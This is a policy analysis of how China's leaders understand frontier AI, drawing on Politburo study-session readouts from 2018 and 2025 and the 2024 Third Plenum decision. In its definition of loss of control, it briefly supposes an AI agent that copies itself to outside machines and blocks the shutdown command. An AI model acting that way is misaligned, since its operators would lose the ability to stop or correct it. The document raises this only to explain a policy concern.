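# What Politburo study sessions and plenum documents show about how China's leaders understand frontier AI

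## Who decides AI policy in China and which texts speak for them

A small group of men at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, which governs China, sets the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). They seldom explain in public how they understand the technology, so outsiders rely on a small number of official texts. Some are summaries of meetings at which the Politburo, the Party's leading body, studies a subject with an expert. Others are decisions that the larger Central Committee adopts at full meetings called plenums, or speeches by the General Secretary, Xi Jinping, and his senior colleagues. Foreign analysts search these texts for signs of whether China's leaders expect AI to become as capable and as dangerous as many of its developers do. How strongly a sentence in these texts indicates the leaders' views depends largely on who approved it.

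### The Party, the government and the ministries

China has parallel Party and state hierarchies, and the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) notes that at each level the Party leader outranks his government counterpart. The Party's Central Committee has 205 members and meets at least once a year. Twenty-three of them make up the Politburo, and seven of those form its Standing Committee, which makes the most important decisions. Xi Jinping has headed the Party since 2012. He is also state president, an office with few powers of its own.

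The State Council is China's cabinet, and the ministries answer to it. Premier Li Qiang, who heads it, ranks second in the Party. Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth, is the most senior vice premier and also chairs the Party's commission on science and technology. Leaders who hold senior positions in both the Party and the government carry Party decisions into government work. Cai Qi, who ranks fifth, chairs the Party commission that oversees the internet regulator.

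Power in the Party runs from the top down, although the Central Committee formally chooses the Politburo. Power is also more concentrated than it was under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, who had to build agreement within the Standing Committee. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping’s Centralization of Authority* (2022) describes how Xi moved decisions from government bodies into Party commissions and made policy "synonymous with" his own leadership. The U.S. commission judged that this improves coordination but makes mistakes harder to correct. If its account is right, Xi's own understanding of AI matters more than Hu's would have.

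*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the AI bureaucracy, describes how work is divided below the leaders. The State Council issues the major development plans, while ministries and agencies of similar rank write almost all the regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator and wrote the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, began coordinating AI policy after the release of ChatGPT, though the leadership never announced this. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises on the long-run direction of the science, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work on standards. Sheehan warns that turf battles among these bodies are hard to see from outside and that parts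 of the guide are informed speculation.

The State Council issued the founding document of China's AI policy, the New Generation AI Development Plan, in July 2017. It set goals for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing AI safety, but growth was the priority. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation in which the science ministry was the key agency. Sheehan thinks the ministry was probably also the plan's lead author.

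### How much authority each kind of text has

Party leaders debate policy in private and publish what they have agreed. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes the usual drafting process. The leadership picks a drafting team and gives it directions. The team does research and writes a draft, and leaders and other interested bodies comment on it, sometimes in several rounds. The responsible body, typically the Politburo, then approves the result. The drafters often settle on a fixed phrase, called a *tifa* (提法, "formulation"), which officials then repeat word for word.

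A small change in such a phrase can signal a large change in policy. Until 2013 the Party gave markets a "fundamental" role in allocating resources; that year it made the role "decisive". The standing formula for acceptable AI, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), deserves equally close reading, which is harder because 安全 means both "safe" and "secure". Wang criticises analysts who inferred a shift in priorities because 安全 appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 five years earlier. Counting words is a poor substitute for examining which phrase leaders adopt, in which document, and whether other officials take it up.

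The table runs from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Who approves it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Plenum decision | The Central Committee, after drafting under the Politburo | The whole Party and, through it, the government |
| Xi's speech in full | Xi, often with the Party body for which he speaks | All Party organisations |
| Readout of a closed meeting | The central leadership, through the state news agency Xinhua | Officials, as political guidance |
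| Premier's or vice premier's speech | The speaker, within the agreed Party line | The ministries under the speaker, as guidance |
| Ministry document | The issuing ministries, with political backing from above | Companies and local officials in its field |
| Party journal article | The editors and, for the weightiest pieces, the Party leadership | Nobody directly |
| Scholar's comment | The scholar | Nobody |

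In Wang's account, the documents that leaders approve collectively rank highest: Party Congress reports, five-year plans and the products of plenums. The Party says the 2013 plenum decision took 200 days to draft and went to Xi repeatedly for revision. The rest of the system responds quickly to such documents. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* recounts that the Central Committee adopted its next big reform decision on 18 July 2024, and that the Party group leading China's legislature met a day later to study the legislature's new tasks. The decision gave the system until 2029 to complete them.

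Xi's speeches carry almost as much authority, because Party rules require lower-level documents to agree with them. The South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party orders cells to make Xi Jinping Thought a priority* reported that the Central Committee's general office has also ordered Party organisations across the country to study them. A speech can also launch policy, as in October 2023, when Xi used one to announce China's Global AI Governance Initiative. LexBlog saw in the initiative an implicit criticism of American limits on China's access to advanced technology. A speech's full text is better evidence than a summary because it preserves the order of the argument and the examples, but it is often published only months later, in the Central Committee's theory journal, *Qiushi*.

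The readout of a Politburo study session gives less, because it condenses Xi's closing remarks and leaves out most of what the expert told the members. Officials still treat it as an instruction. For example, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points to 2021 ministry guidance on blockchain that quoted a 2019 study session. Study session readouts on AI are also scarce. The official list in People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习* has 24 sessions between October 2022 and April 2026, and AI was the title subject of only one.

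The order in the middle of the table is an inference. Wang does not rank a premier's speech against a readout, so this report orders them by the rank of the person whose views each text conveys. Senior officials are under pressure to show loyalty by repeating Xi's formulas, so the informative parts of a premier's speech are those that go further than Xi has.

A text's political authority is also distinct from its legal force. A company can operate despite a vague warning in a readout, but it must complete the registration and testing that the Cyberspace Administration requires before it releases a model to the public. State Council documents outrank those of individual ministries. A translation by Geopolitechs shows that the State Council addressed its 2025 "opinions" on AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through the economy and public services, to every province and ministry. OODA Loop's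 *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* argues that such opinions work as directives despite their mild name.

Newspaper and journal articles differ in authority. An editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, carries the Central Committee's approval, and a "commentator" article ranks just below it. A senior official's signed article in a lesser paper may express only one of several views in circulation. Scholars lack this authority, but some have influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced terms and requirements in China's AI regulations back to academics, officials and journalists, and the Party assigns scholars to lecture the Politburo. A scholar's remark may therefore foreshadow policy, but on its own it is weak evidence of what Xi thinks.

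### Frontier AI, AGI, scaling and loss of control

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the leading model can change within months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 led the index in December 2024 with a score of about 143. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed it by the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed both in April.

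*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. For example, a single system would qualify if it could do the work of a tax lawyer, a chemist and a software engineer, and learn a fourth profession as readily as a person could. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is often looser and can mean little more than AI with many uses. The 2017 plan listed "general" AI models and theory as research subjects. China Brief (2025) takes this as an early commitment to AI that generalises, but it would be rash to read the plan as a decision to build AI that matches people.

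*Scaling* means improving AI by training and running it with more computing power and data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2 a year earlier. The two models had much the same design, but GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Developers now also scale by letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

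*Loss of control* (失控) means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot correct. For example, an AI agent managing a company's servers might copy itself to machines elsewhere and block the shutdown command, so that the engineers can no longer stop it. A chatbot that gives false medical advice also does harm, but this is an ordinary failure because its operator can still switch it off. The idea of loss of control is familiar inside the Chinese bureaucracy. Sheehan notes that it features prominently in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration published in 2025.

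### Where Chinese models stand in late 2026

The best Chinese models trail the American frontier by several months. In the most recent estimate, Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls on chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, within a range of four to 14, and that none has been at the frontier in that time. In April, CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. A Mozilla report found a smaller gap of four months for models whose weights anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

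Chinese readers may get a more optimistic picture. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the other figures, because a gap of a few percent in score can amount to a lag of half a year. The frontier on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag comes to about eight points, on a scale where the best models of 2025 scored around 150.

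### What would count as grasp

A leader can praise AI as strategic and warn of its risks without knowing much about it. Four tests help show whether such statements reflect understanding.

The first is whether the speaker names the relevant technology, such as large language models or agents that carry out long tasks on their own, because "AI" alone could equally mean face recognition. Helen Toner of Georgetown University applied much the same standard to the Politburo's 2025 study session in DigiChina's *Forum*, and found no mention of language models, agents or AGI in the readout. She did not conclude that the leaders were unaware of them, since they may have preferred not to stress them to an outside audience. For the same reason, an omission is weaker evidence of ignorance than a mistake.

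Getting the trend right is harder to fake. It can be checked against Epoch AI's figures, which show that the frontier has advanced more than twice as fast as models that do not use step-by-step reasoning. Someone would pass this test by expecting AI systems to take over work they cannot yet do and saying roughly what work, but would fail by describing AI as a mature tool that now only needs wider use.

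Third, a speaker should distinguish between kinds of risk. Banned political content, job losses, attackers using AI to break into a power grid, and AI systems escaping their operators' control have different causes and need different remedies. A general reference to "risks and challenges" doesn't distinguish between them.

The last test is whether policy follows from the diagnosis. A leader who took loss of control seriously would assign a body to test for it and give that body powers, money and a deadline. A dull administrative clause can therefore be better evidence than a striking phrase. Because teams draft most of these texts, a text that passes any of the four tests is stronger evidence that the knowledge has reached the leadership's drafters than that Xi shares it.

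### Main texts since 2017

- July 2017: State Council, New Generation AI Development Plan
- October 2018: readout of the Politburo's first study session on AI
- April 2023: readout of a Politburo meeting that mentions AGI
- October 2023: Xi's announcement of the Global AI Governance Initiative
- July 2024: decision of the Central Committee's Third Plenum
- April 2025: readout of the Politburo's second study session on AI
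- July 2025: Premier Li Qiang's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai
- August 2025: State Council opinions on AI Plus
- October 2025: Fourth Plenum recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan
- January 2026: readout of a Politburo study session on industries of the future
- May 2026: announcement of a US–China government dialogue on AI, after Xi's summit with President Trump
- July 2026: World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) expected Xi to set out AI priorities

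## Politburo study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025

The Politburo has publicly devoted two collective study sessions to AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. Both ended with a speech by Xi Jinping. Outsiders know the sessions almost entirely through Xinhua's readouts, which are only a page or two long. How much they can learn from these depends on how officials prepare a session and what is left out before publication.

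### From the choice of topic to the readout

Hu Jintao started the Politburo's study sessions in December 2002, as part of a campaign to make the Party keep learning. In *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, Hart (2021) counted 151 sessions by June 2021, or about eight a year, and most were held on the day of the Politburo's monthly meeting. They have since become slightly less frequent. A defence session on 30 July 2026 was the 27th since the current Politburo took office in October 2022, according to a Xinhua report on Dangjian, a Party-building website.

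*The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) describes two ways a topic can reach the Politburo. Politburo members may propose subjects from their own policy fields, or the Central Committee's General Office, a Party commission or a policy institution may submit one. The General Secretary presumably makes the final choice. Hart adds that Xi chairs many of the commissions that send in proposals, so he influences the proposals as well as the final choice.

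Outsiders learn which topic was chosen, but not who proposed it, when, or which other topics were considered, so they can only guess at the reasons for the 2025 session's timing. The usual explanation is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models caused a worldwide stir in January 2025. ChinaTalk estimated that planning begun that month would have led to a session in April. That would have required quick preparation, since lecturers normally get three to six months' notice. Planning may therefore have begun in late 2024, before anyone in the leadership had heard much about DeepSeek.

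*Where 'top student' has a new meaning* (Wu, Jiang and Li, 2011) bases that lead time on accounts from former lecturers. The General Office sends a topic to an institution, which nominates a speaker and assembles a team to write a draft. The office reviews the draft and returns it for revision. Zhang Baijia, a Party historian who lectured in 2008, went through three or four drafts. He said the final text came out of group discussion and largely did not give the speaker's own opinion. Jia Kang, a finance ministry researcher who lectured in 2010, said speakers could not raise points outside their approved notes. The energy specialist Zhou Dadi said that when experts disagree, the lecturer has to tell the leaders which view is mainstream.

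These accounts date from Hu's time, but the vetting is unlikely to have loosened under Xi. Zhang thought scientists had more freedom than people who lectured on politics. Even so, a minority opinion (such as that AI systems may soon escape human control, or that language models are a dead end) would probably reach the Politburo only as one position among several.

The session takes place in Huairen Hall, inside the Zhongnanhai leadership compound in Beijing, and lasts about two hours. Gore puts the lecture at 80 minutes, questions and discussion at 30, and the General Secretary's closing remarks at ten. The Party does not publish the lecture. The 2025 readout summarized it in one sentence, stating that Professor Zheng Nanning explained the subject and made suggestions for work. Readers cannot tell from this whether he discussed language models at length or suggested the new safety measures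 that Xi went on to announce.

The official readouts also give the discussion one sentence, which reports that the members listened carefully and took part. Members have had real discussions at some past sessions. In 2008, Zhang and a fellow lecturer argued that economic reform would get harder as it deepened, and some leaders replied that the early years had been harder. Gore recounts that Hu opened the questions at a 2004 session by asking about financial security, and later discussed it privately with the lecturer. The members' questions about AI would probably be the best evidence of what they understand, but none are public.

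Then Xi speaks, and he seems to take much longer than ten minutes. From two study session speeches that the Party later released, Gore estimated that Xi needed 45 to 50 minutes to deliver one of almost 7,000 characters and nearly half an hour for one of 4,300. Speeches that long aren't improvised, and Gore suspects that Xi and the lecturer coordinate beforehand, in which case the "concluding" remarks aren't a reaction to the lecture. The April 2025 readout reports Xi's remarks in roughly 800 characters, which would take less than six minutes to say at the same pace. If he spoke for as long as he did in the shorter of Gore's two cases, more than four-fifths of the speech is missing from the readout.

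Translations lose a little more detail. In 2018, official media provided considerably less detail in English than in Chinese, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) pointed out. Careful independent translators also make mistakes. In 2025, Xi conceded that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies. The side-by-side text in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* includes this sentence, but CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) omits it. Someone who read only the CSET translation would think Xi was more satisfied with China's progress than he was.

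The Party occasionally releases more of a speech later. It published Xi's November 2015 remarks on Marxist political economy in August 2020, when he was again promoting the subject. A collection of his writings on Party building, summarised in a June 2026 Xinhua report on China Military Online, includes parts of his remarks at sessions in 2012 and 2014. Such releases can restore some of Xi's argument, but not the lecture or the discussion.

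This selection makes sense if the readout is mainly for officials. The Center for Strategic Translation describes the topics as signals of priorities to officials across the country, as well as lessons for the Politburo. These signals reach well below the central leadership. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the AI readout required reading in its May 2025 study guide for staff and students. The optional reading included an article on Xi's statements about AI by Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo in 2018.

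Analysts disagree about whether the members also learn anything. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes the sessions as partly a way to gather expert input and refine the leaders' thinking. Gore thinks that under Xi they have come to resemble a "political charade". Part of his evidence is that Xi replaced many of the scholars with officials. In Hu's first term, 88 scholars gave all the lectures, whereas Xi invited 35 non-scholars in his own first term. This evidence is weaker for sessions on technology, because Xi has continued to invite scientists to those.

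### How often the Politburo studies technology

The table below lists the sessions on science and technology since late 2017. It combines Gore's list, which ends in October 2020, with People's Daily Online's table for the current Politburo, which starts in October 2022. The source for the 2021 session, which falls between the two lists, is a Xinhua report on China Daily's language website. The table may be missing other sessions from that period.

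| Date | Topic | Lecturer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Big data | Mei Hong, university vice-president |
| October 2018 | AI | Gao Wen, Peking University |
| October 2019 | Blockchain | Chen Chun, Zhejiang University |
| October 2020 | Quantum technology | Xue Qikun, vice-president of Tsinghua University |
| October 2021 | Digital economy | Lü Jian, president of Nanjing University |
| February 2023 | Basic research | Gong Qihuang, president of Peking University |
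| February 2024 | New energy technology and energy security | Liu Jizhen, director of a national energy laboratory |
| April 2025 | AI development and supervision | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| January 2026 | Industries of the future | Yu Xiaohui, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |

Hart noticed that Xi introduced sessions on a single technology, whereas Hu's Politburo had preferred broad subjects such as the national science strategy. From 2017 to 2021, the Politburo held one session on digital or quantum technology towards the end of each year. The 2018 session on AI therefore shows only that the leaders considered it one of several important technologies. They held a similar session on blockchain a year later.

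The second session is a stronger signal. According to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), no other scientific or technological subject had come up twice. Party doctrine and discipline have had more sessions than AI, though, with five on the official list for the current Politburo. That list omits the thirteenth session, which fell between February and May 2024.

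Study sessions also discuss AI when their titles don't mention it. Xi named it in October 2021 among the technologies behind the digital economy, and at the defence session in July 2026 he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent" technology. The dates of the two AI sessions don't show how fast the leaders react to events, because they may deal with a subject for years before it gets a study session. ChinaTalk observed that the first session came about two and a half years after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the second about two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But an ordinary Politburo meeting took up AGI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared.

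### Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning

Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, is a computer scientist known for his work on video coding and computer vision, the study of how to make machines interpret images. He is a professor at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He had also just joined the expert committee advising the government on how to carry out its 2017 AI plan, so the Politburo heard about the state of AI from someone involved in the policy.

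Zheng Nanning, who lectured in 2025, works on computer vision and pattern recognition at Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he was once president. He is also a member of the Academy of Engineering. According to ChinaTalk's profile, he has long experience of state programmes and was once chief scientist for information science in the 863 Program, the government's long-running high-technology scheme. He took his doctorate in Japan in the 1980s and later set up one of China's first undergraduate majors in AI. In recent years he has moved towards robotics and "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world through a machine.

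In her comments on the 2025 readout in DigiChina's *Forum*, Helen Toner called Zheng an "old-school" machine-learning researcher, a point she credited to Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Because his fields were not the ones that were booming, she took his selection as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the recent developments. The description is fair. By April 2025 the frontier was advancing through large language models and through training them to reason step by step, and China had plenty of scientists who worked on that.

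But whoever picks the lecturers seems to go by rank more than by specialism. All eight lecturers in the table up to April 2025 belonged to one of China's two national academies of science and engineering. At least five were, or had been, the president or vice-president of a university. People reach such positions late in their careers, for work they did long before. Selection by rank would probably have produced someone like Zheng even if the Politburo had been very interested in language models.

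The session's subject, AI's "development and supervision", supports the same reading, because experience of running research programmes may matter more for it than recent papers. If a team still writes the lecture, the speaker's publications are also a poor guide to its content. A vision researcher can present material on language models that colleagues have drafted.

The organisers may also have chosen Zheng because of his field. Embodied AI was among the four industries of the future that China's leaders singled out at the annual legislative meetings in March 2025, and Zheng had lectured on it in 2023. The Politburo may have been interested in a different frontier from the one that most occupied OpenAI. Part of Toner's inference would then still hold, since language models wouldn't have been at the centre of attention. It is less plausible that the leading specialists in language models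 were ineligible because they work for companies, since Gore records that business executives have lectured under Xi.

The choice of Zheng is therefore weak evidence, and Toner herself used it only to support a broader point about how little the official message had changed. ChinaTalk drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same choice, noting that both lecturers had spoken about the risks of AI and likening them to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two deep learning pioneers best known for their warnings. Its evidence for Gao is a 2021 paper he co-wrote on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI, so the paper cannot have been a reason for choosing him in 2018. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and wants philosophers and lawyers to help with its risks, which is sensible but commits him to little. He has also named giving machines "self-awareness" and emotions as one of the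 field's great challenges, whereas Bengio would be more likely to consider it a danger.

### What changed between the two readouts

Xi's basic description of AI hardly changed between 2018 and 2025. In both years he called it a "strategic technology" leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. In 2018 he compared it to the lead goose of a flock, which pulls the others along. He also said that mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science were driving AI forward, and that its new features included deep learning, cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous operation. This list follows the government's 2017 AI plan almost word for word, so the speech's drafters more likely took it from existing documents than from Gao's lecture.

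The 2025 readout had no such list. Xi referred to the rapid progress of "new generation" AI but did not say what had progressed. Toner noticed that the readout does not mention "AGI" or "large language model". Neither term appears in the 2018 readout either, though that is no surprise. The 2025 readout does worse at naming the relevant technology than the 2018 one, even though it came after ChatGPT. Toner was struck most by how similar the two readouts were, given how much AI had changed.

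The leaders' view of China's own position changed between 2018 and 2025. In 2018 Xi asked scientists to push into the "no man's land" at the frontier, and wanted key technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". In 2025 he claimed that the country's overall strength in AI had made a "systematic leap", but admitted to the weaknesses in theory and core technology. Self-reliance was now in the headline, and Xi named high-end chips and basic software as the things to master. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the passage as a direct answer to American technology controls. The aim was a system of hardware and software that is 自主可控, "autonomously controllable", which DigiChina's editor notes means free of troublesome foreign suppliers. The term does not refer to keeping an AI system under human control, although a translation can easily give that impression.

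Xi also had a firmer idea in 2025 of how the state should help. He promised to use China's "new whole-of-nation system", under which the government concentrates resources on national goals, but he wanted companies to lead innovation. The readout lists intellectual property rules, taxes, government procurement, finance and access to public facilities as policy tools. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that DeepSeek's success had not changed the strategy and that the government would keep supporting AI without trying to run it. Xi, who in 2018 had told officials at every level to study the frontier of science, now wanted AI taught at all stages of schooling and to the general public.

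Both sessions covered applications of AI, but the 2025 session gave them more prominence. Much of the 2018 readout lists uses, from education, medicine and transport to care for the elderly and the "deep application of AI in the field of public security". The 2025 headline called for a strong orientation towards applications, but the readout dropped the long list and mostly covered industrial uses, namely upgrading old industries and opening up new ones. This change does not show that Xi had lost interest in surveillance, because the Politburo had covered policing eight weeks earlier in a separate session on building a "safer China".

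Xi said in 2025 that AI should lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research and speed up discovery in every field, a use that was not on the 2018 list. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute pointed out that AI researchers abroad use the phrase for leaps in what AI can do, and that a March 2025 article in the *People's Daily* used it in that sense among others. Although Xi applied it to the way scientists work, his claim is still larger than any on the 2018 list, which was mostly about using AI to improve existing services.

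ChinaTalk suspected that putting applications first meant a preference for spreading existing technology over inventing more of it. The text only partly supports this, because Xi still said in 2025 that China could not gain an advantage in AI without breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, nearly repeating what he said in 2018.

Xi ended the 2025 session by calling AI a potential "international public good". He offered to help developing countries build their technical abilities, and wanted a global framework of rules and standards soon. This was new for a study session on AI, as the 2018 text mentions other countries only as competitors, but it was already Chinese policy, since Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The newsletter Sinocism read these remarks as a clever reply to a draft American rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers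 for access to AI chips.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment quoted Xi as calling AI a "global public good" and thought the term was borrowed directly from a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists had made in Venice in 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. If so, Xi's drafters had read work by people who worry about catastrophic risk. But ChinaTalk had checked the Chinese wording and found two differences. Xi said "international" (国际), which Xinhua's English service translated as "global". The scientists had also called AI *safety* a public good, because every country gains when any of them prevents a disaster, whereas Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, as something for China to share. ChinaTalk still thought the scientists' phrase might have influenced Xi's. If it did, the drafters used the phrase without the concern about safety that had prompted it.

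### The safety paragraph of 2025

In 2018, Xi raised safety near the end of a long passage on public services. He asked for more work to analyse and prevent the "potential risks" of AI, and for the technology to be safe, reliable and controllable. He then called for research on legal, ethical and social questions, and for accompanying laws and ethical rules.

In 2025 supervision was part of the session's official topic, and risk had its own paragraph. Xi said AI brings unprecedented opportunities as well as unprecedented risks and challenges. He said China must grasp how the technology is developing and move faster on laws, policies, rules for its use and ethical standards. He also said it must build systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). The paragraph ends with the 2018 formula that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

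The 2025 readout devoted about as much text to safety as the 2018 readout did, though it was shorter overall. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it unusual for so senior a document to spend a whole paragraph on safety rather than the more common sentence or two. That paragraph is two sentences long in Chinese and makes up little more than a tenth of Xi's reported remarks. DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout also has two sentences on risk, law and ethics. In 2025 Xi added the word "unprecedented" and the three systems, and his drafters moved the subject so that it no longer came after public services.

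"Unprecedented" is also a little stronger in English than the Chinese phrase Xi used for the risks. He called the opportunities 前所未有, which means that nothing like them has existed before, but he called the risks 前所未遇, which means that "we" have not encountered anything like them before, though others may have. This one-character difference is weak evidence, particularly because Chinese political writing often uses paired phrases that differ slightly. Still, according to Wagner and Zhou, no Chinese leader had described the risks of AI in such terms before.

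The call for monitoring, warning and response is more interesting because it describes something officials could build. Monitoring means watching what AI systems do or can do. Early warning requires somebody to decide in advance which signs should raise an alarm, and emergency response requires people with the authority to act on it. A government could use such a system against an AI agent that copies itself out of its operators' reach, or equally against a wave of faked videos, a leak of personal data or a failure in an automated power grid.

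The source of the wording might show which of these Xi had in mind. ChinaTalk found the closest parallel in a document that the China AI Safety and Development Association circulated at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. One stated aim of the association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". ChinaTalk inferred from this that the Party's top leaders were listening to safety-minded experts such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan.

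The phrase is at least as likely to have come from emergency management, where monitoring, warning and response are standard stages. A Chinese official would recognise them from plans for floods and epidemics. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 ethical guidelines for AI and in the revised national emergency plan of February 2025. Xue Lan's own influence may also have come through emergency management, which was the subject of his lecture to the Politburo in November 2019. The measures are no less useful if so, but the phrase can't show that Xi had accepted the safety researchers' account of the danger.

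Singer made the strongest case that the leadership's view had changed. He called the passage Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He argued that the specific measures pointed to regulatory action soon and suggested that the leaders saw a need to deal with "substantial risks from powerful AI models". He also thought the passage made the new safety association look more influential, though he accepted that advocates of AI safety were still a minority in Chinese technology policy.

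Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" the existing policy. They agreed that "unprecedented" suggested greater concern, and that the three systems were more specific than anything before. But they found no account in the speech of what might go wrong. Xi named no technology and described no scenario, and the rules then in force dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias. Chinese standards bodies and national security experts had begun to write about graver dangers, including existential ones, so the Politburo may well have discussed them that afternoon, which Wagner and Zhou called plausible but unconfirmed.

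Singer was right that Xi had not acknowledged risk so directly before, and Wagner and Zhou's account does not contradict him. But Singer went beyond the text when he attached the risks to "powerful AI models", because the readout would fit worries about fraud, unemployment and online rumours just as well. Wagner and Zhou's reading of what worried Xi is safer, and only a fuller text of the speech could improve on it.

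They also disagreed about what would happen next. Singer expected new rules soon. Wagner and Zhou were not sure that a speech from Xi would make the agencies that write China's AI standards work faster, because those agencies already had detailed work plans.

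## The 2024 Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight and what later plenums kept

On 18 July 2024, nine months before the Politburo's second study session on AI, the Central Committee's Third Plenum adopted a decision that ranks above any study session text. It includes an instruction to 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which the official English version translates as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The instruction is twelve characters long, in a document of about 50 pages. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) interpreted it as a reference to AI's potential to endanger humans. A consultancy concluded from the same decision that Beijing still cared mainly about what chatbots write.

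### The clause and the risks around it

The official English text of the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024) places the AI clause in item 51, on "public security governance", in the part on national security. The item begins with major emergencies and disaster relief, then covers accidents at work, food and drugs, and biological hazards. Its last sentence addresses AI together with cybersecurity.

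In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) inferred from the items listed alongside AI safety that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. He was confident that they did not mean AI-generated content, because the decision covers that elsewhere.

The clause's position is weak evidence by itself, since the drafters may simply have added it to the nearest list of dangers. But Xi's report to the 2022 Party Congress had a similar passage, which covered accidents, disasters, food, drugs and biological hazards but not AI. Somebody decided that AI belonged with them at some point between October 2022 and July 2024, the period in which ChatGPT came out.

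The AI system is also the only part of item 51 that the Party wants officials to set up (建立). Everything else in the item already exists, and the Party wants them to improve, refine or strengthen it. In the same decision, it asks them to improve (完善) the existing mechanisms for generative AI, which makes sense because China had had binding rules on it since 2023. If the leaders had only wanted better control of chatbots' output, they would have had no reason to ask for a new system as well.

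In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a selection of quotations that ChinaTalk published, Bit Wise found four mentions of AI in the decision and did not consider AI a central focus.

| Part of the decision | Chinese wording | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial policy (item 8) | 完善……战略性产业发展政策和治理体系 | Better policies and governance for eight "strategic industries", including AI |
| Belt and Road Initiative | 加强……多边合作平台建设 | More platforms for international cooperation in AI, energy, tax, finance and other fields |
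| Cyberspace (item 40) | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 | Better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI |
| Public security (item 51) | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | A new system of AI safety oversight |

Item 8 lists AI between "next-generation information technology" and aerospace, and nothing in it suggests that AI might change the economy more than new materials or high-end equipment would. Item 40, which is mostly about online news, public opinion and the protection of minors, contains the only mention of a particular kind of AI. None of the four passages refers to AGI, large language models or agents.

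Xi's published explanation of the decision shows that his bigger worries about technology in general were that China still depended too much on key technologies that others control and that its capacity for innovation fell short of what the economy needed.

### What 安全 and 监管 can mean

The Chinese word 安全 can leave open whether a danger comes from accidents ("safety") or from enemies ("security"), but an English translator has to choose one or use both. All six hazards in item 51 involve this word or a closely related one. The official translators rendered it as "safety" in "food and drug safety", as "security" in "cybersecurity", and as both in "biosafety and biosecurity".

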